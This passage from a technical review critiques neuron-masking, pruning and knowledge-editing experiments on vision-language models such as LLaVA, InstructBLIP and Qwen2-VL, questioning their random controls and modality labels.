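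They measured CLIPScore and perplexity, which rises when the model assigns low probabilities to the words of a text. On pictures of cars, masking the first four neurons lowered CLIPScore from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed about the same. Masking the fifth raised perplexity from 2.26 to about 8,560, and the model stopped producing meaningful text.

The same five neurons had this effect for all ten kinds of object. Three are in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from 0. Once the model collapsed, it failed on text-only input as well as on pictures. Masking the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

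Lu and colleagues also report a collapse after masking only four units, but those units are coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output vector, not neurons in the sense used for visual and text labels.

InstructBLIP collapsed only after many more neurons were switched off, although its language model is also Vicuna. The number ranged from 1,200 to 10,600, depending on the object. Part of the difference may come from the neuron ranking, which also included gradients for InstructBLIP. The researchers acknowledge that their method finds a set large enough to cause collapse, but not necessarily the smallest one.

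These neurons make the usual comparison with random neurons less reliable. The five of them are about 0.0014% of LLaVA's total. A random 2% sample has only a 10% chance of containing even one, and about three chances in a billion of containing all five. A selection that favours large activations is much more likely to include them. Switching off the selected set could then do far more damage than switching off the random set, even if the thousands of other selected neurons did nothing. Matching the random neurons by layer wouldn't solve this. A fairer control would also match activation size, or remove the critical neurons from every set before the comparison.

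When Lu and colleagues masked 17% to 30% of the units they tested in LLaVA's image encoder, CLIPScore fell below 22 but perplexity stayed within a few times its original value. The model still wrote fluently, but its descriptions no longer fitted the pictures, so it had lost vision without collapsing. Masking visual neurons in the language model should have a similar effect if the labels are right.

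### Shared neurons and the same problem

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* has a better random control than most studies. It compared switching off the shared neurons with switching off random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers and the same kinds of weight matrix, and the random sets did notably less damage. But switching off the shared neurons reduced the MathVista score to 0.0 in three vision-language models, which looks like a collapse.

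The researchers conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for reasoning and specific to it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful because performance dropped similarly on other benchmarks, as we would expect if the model had stopped working altogether. MathVista also includes multiple-choice questions, so a model that could still follow instructions would usually get some right by guessing.

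The selection rule keeps only neurons that matter on every input, so switching them off is likely to severely damage the model. The rule would also pick neurons like the five in LLaVA whether or not they are related to mathematics. These neurons are shared between two models rather than two modalities, so the result can't confirm any multimodal label.

### Pruning the unknown neurons

Xu and colleagues tested one of their four labels, "unknown", by masking neurons in LLaVA 1.5 with a high probability of that label. They then asked the model 1,000 questions about COCO photographs and had GPT-4 judge the answers. For comparison, they masked the same number of random neurons.

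| Share of neurons removed | Accuracy without unknown neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 3.2% | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| 6.4% | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| 10.2% | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| 14.6% | 58.9 | 54.3 |

At every level, the drop in accuracy from removing unknown neurons was between 54% and 59% of the drop from removing random ones. The 1.2-point gap in the second row could easily be due to chance, since a score based on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The larger gaps in the lower rows are more convincing, but the rows aren't independent tests, because each set of unknown neurons contains the smaller sets.

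The label therefore has some predictive value, because these neurons matter less than average. But a loss of 6.7 points at 14.6% is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that unknown neurons are redundant. Many of them may instead respond to something small or rare. Such a neuron would fire strongly on only a few tokens, so setting it to zero would change little except when the thing it responds to appears.

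Xu and colleagues report no such test for visual, text or multimodal neurons, even though their rule provides the clearest candidates. One could test the visual label directly by masking their clearly visual neurons, then running one benchmark with pictures and one without.

### Which scores find the neurons that matter

Researchers also use masking to compare selection criteria, assuming that a better criterion finds neurons whose removal does more damage. Huang and colleagues compared their own scores this way, apparently on TextVQA.

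Switching off neurons chosen by activation frequency alone left the score at 0.88 to 0.89, almost the same as the 0.90 for random neurons. Choosing them by mean activation or either of the two attention-weighted scores lowered it little more, to 0.85 to 0.89. An equal mix of mean and maximum activation lowered it to 0.17 with free selection, but only to 0.81 to 0.83 with the other three ways of sharing out the neurons.

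The sudden fall might have happened because free selection included a few critical neurons that the other selections missed. Most of the selected neurons are in the shallow layers and a few are in the last ones, similar to the positions of the critical neurons in LLaVA. However, nobody has shown that Qwen2-VL has such neurons. Masking the neurons found only in the damaging set would test this explanation.

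Huang and colleagues tried replacing neurons' activations with zero, −0.1 and the lowest activation in the layer, and report that the choice had a large effect. Replacing the activations of the selected neurons with a slightly negative value lowered performance, but doing the same to random neurons did not.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can do damage even if the neuron carries no information about the picture. If the activation is always about 6, whatever the input, later layers may depend on that constant. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average on image tokens would keep the constant and remove only what varies from one picture to another.

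*From Heads to Neurons* uses four vision-language tasks to compare criteria for choosing which neurons to mask. The researchers masked the top 1% of neurons under each criterion in LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They chose the neurons on 7,000 images and measured the damage on 3,000 others. Their own method, HONES, first finds the attention heads that matter to a task, then disrupts those heads and picks the neurons whose contribution to the right answer falls most.

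| Criterion for the top 1% | Average fall in LLaVA 1.5 | Average fall in Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Entropy of activation frequencies | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Activation frequency | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Mean activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| HONES without the attention heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |

The entropy rule did worst of the criteria. In Qwen2.5-VL, masking the neurons it selected did less damage than masking randomly selected ones, and even improved question answering by 2.4%. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' result for cultures.

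The averages may include a copying error, because the reported falls on the text-reading task for entropy, frequency and mean activation are identical in the two models to two decimal places. The main result holds without that task, since HONES still does at least twice as much damage as any other method in the table. The researchers attribute mean activation to Xu and colleagues, who used a different rule, so the comparison doesn't test Xu and colleagues' labels.

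One per cent of LLaVA 1.5 is about 3,500 neurons, and switching off five critical ones would be enough to stop the model working. Because the fall was only 18%, the HONES set probably doesn't include all five. The neurons HONES selects seem more specific to these tasks than the five critical neurons are.

The researchers also tried to improve the models by freezing their weights and learning a scaling factor for each neuron in the most influential group for a task. LLaVA's average score rose from 0.572 to 0.595 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 0.626 to 0.640. Scaling the same number of random neurons changed neither average by more than 0.001. The gains are small, but general damage to the model can't explain them.

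HONES finds neurons that are specific to tasks, not to pictures or words. All four tasks use images, so a neuron that helps write any short answer, with or without a picture, would score well.

### Editing one list and testing the other

A researcher can also change what neurons contribute and see which questions are affected. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* does this with facts about entities, and edits to those facts often failed on text-only questions.

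The size of this failure depends heavily on the editing method. After editing with FiNE, an earlier neuron-editing method, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 86.5% of questions with a picture and 68.3% of text-only questions, and LLaVA 1.5 did so for 97.0% and 92.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached at least 98% on both kinds of question in every model but badly disturbed the answers to unrelated questions.

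The editing method SERAC showed the largest gap, about 99.6% against 27%. It stores edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide when to apply them. Its failure on text-only questions therefore reflects the classifier and is not evidence of where the model stores its knowledge.

DECODE, the paper's own method, is a better test because it edits the text neurons and the visual neurons in separate stages. It adjusts the output weights of the text neurons using text-only questions, and those of the visual neurons using questions that show the entity without naming it. The table gives the share of questions the model answered with the new fact after each stage.

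| Model | Neurons edited | Text-only questions | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Visual | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| InstructBLIP | Visual, then text | 96.3% | 91.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Text | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Visual | 63.9% | 88.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Text, then visual | 94.5% | 91.1% |

Editing the visual neurons worked almost as well on text-only questions as editing the text neurons did, with a difference of only two points in each model. It should have had little effect if the two lists belonged to separate pathways. The result is most surprising for InstructBLIP, where the two lists have almost no neurons in common.

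Editing the text neurons has the effect the labels predict, since the new fact transferred poorly to questions with a picture, especially in LLaVA, where it appeared in only about a quarter of the answers. The other half of the test fails. Editing both lists works best, which is a good practical reason to use the method even if the pathways aren't separate.

The transfer from visual neurons to text-only questions might not mean that the model stores the fact in one place. Some neurons on the visual list are generic, like InstructBLIP's "golf" neuron. If such a neuron fires on many inputs, training its output weights to produce a new answer could push the model towards that answer whenever it fires. The edits did disturb answers to unrelated questions. In InstructBLIP, the similarity between old and new answers to these questions was about 46% after editing only the visual neurons, compared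 with about 58% after editing only the text neurons.

The two stages also differ in their training questions as well as their neurons. When an edit to the text neurons fails on pictures, the cause could be the neurons or the lack of pictures during the edit. Editing the text neurons with picture questions, and the visual neurons with text-only questions, would separate the two explanations. Repeating both edits on random neurons with similar activations would show how much of the success depends on the lists of labelled neurons.
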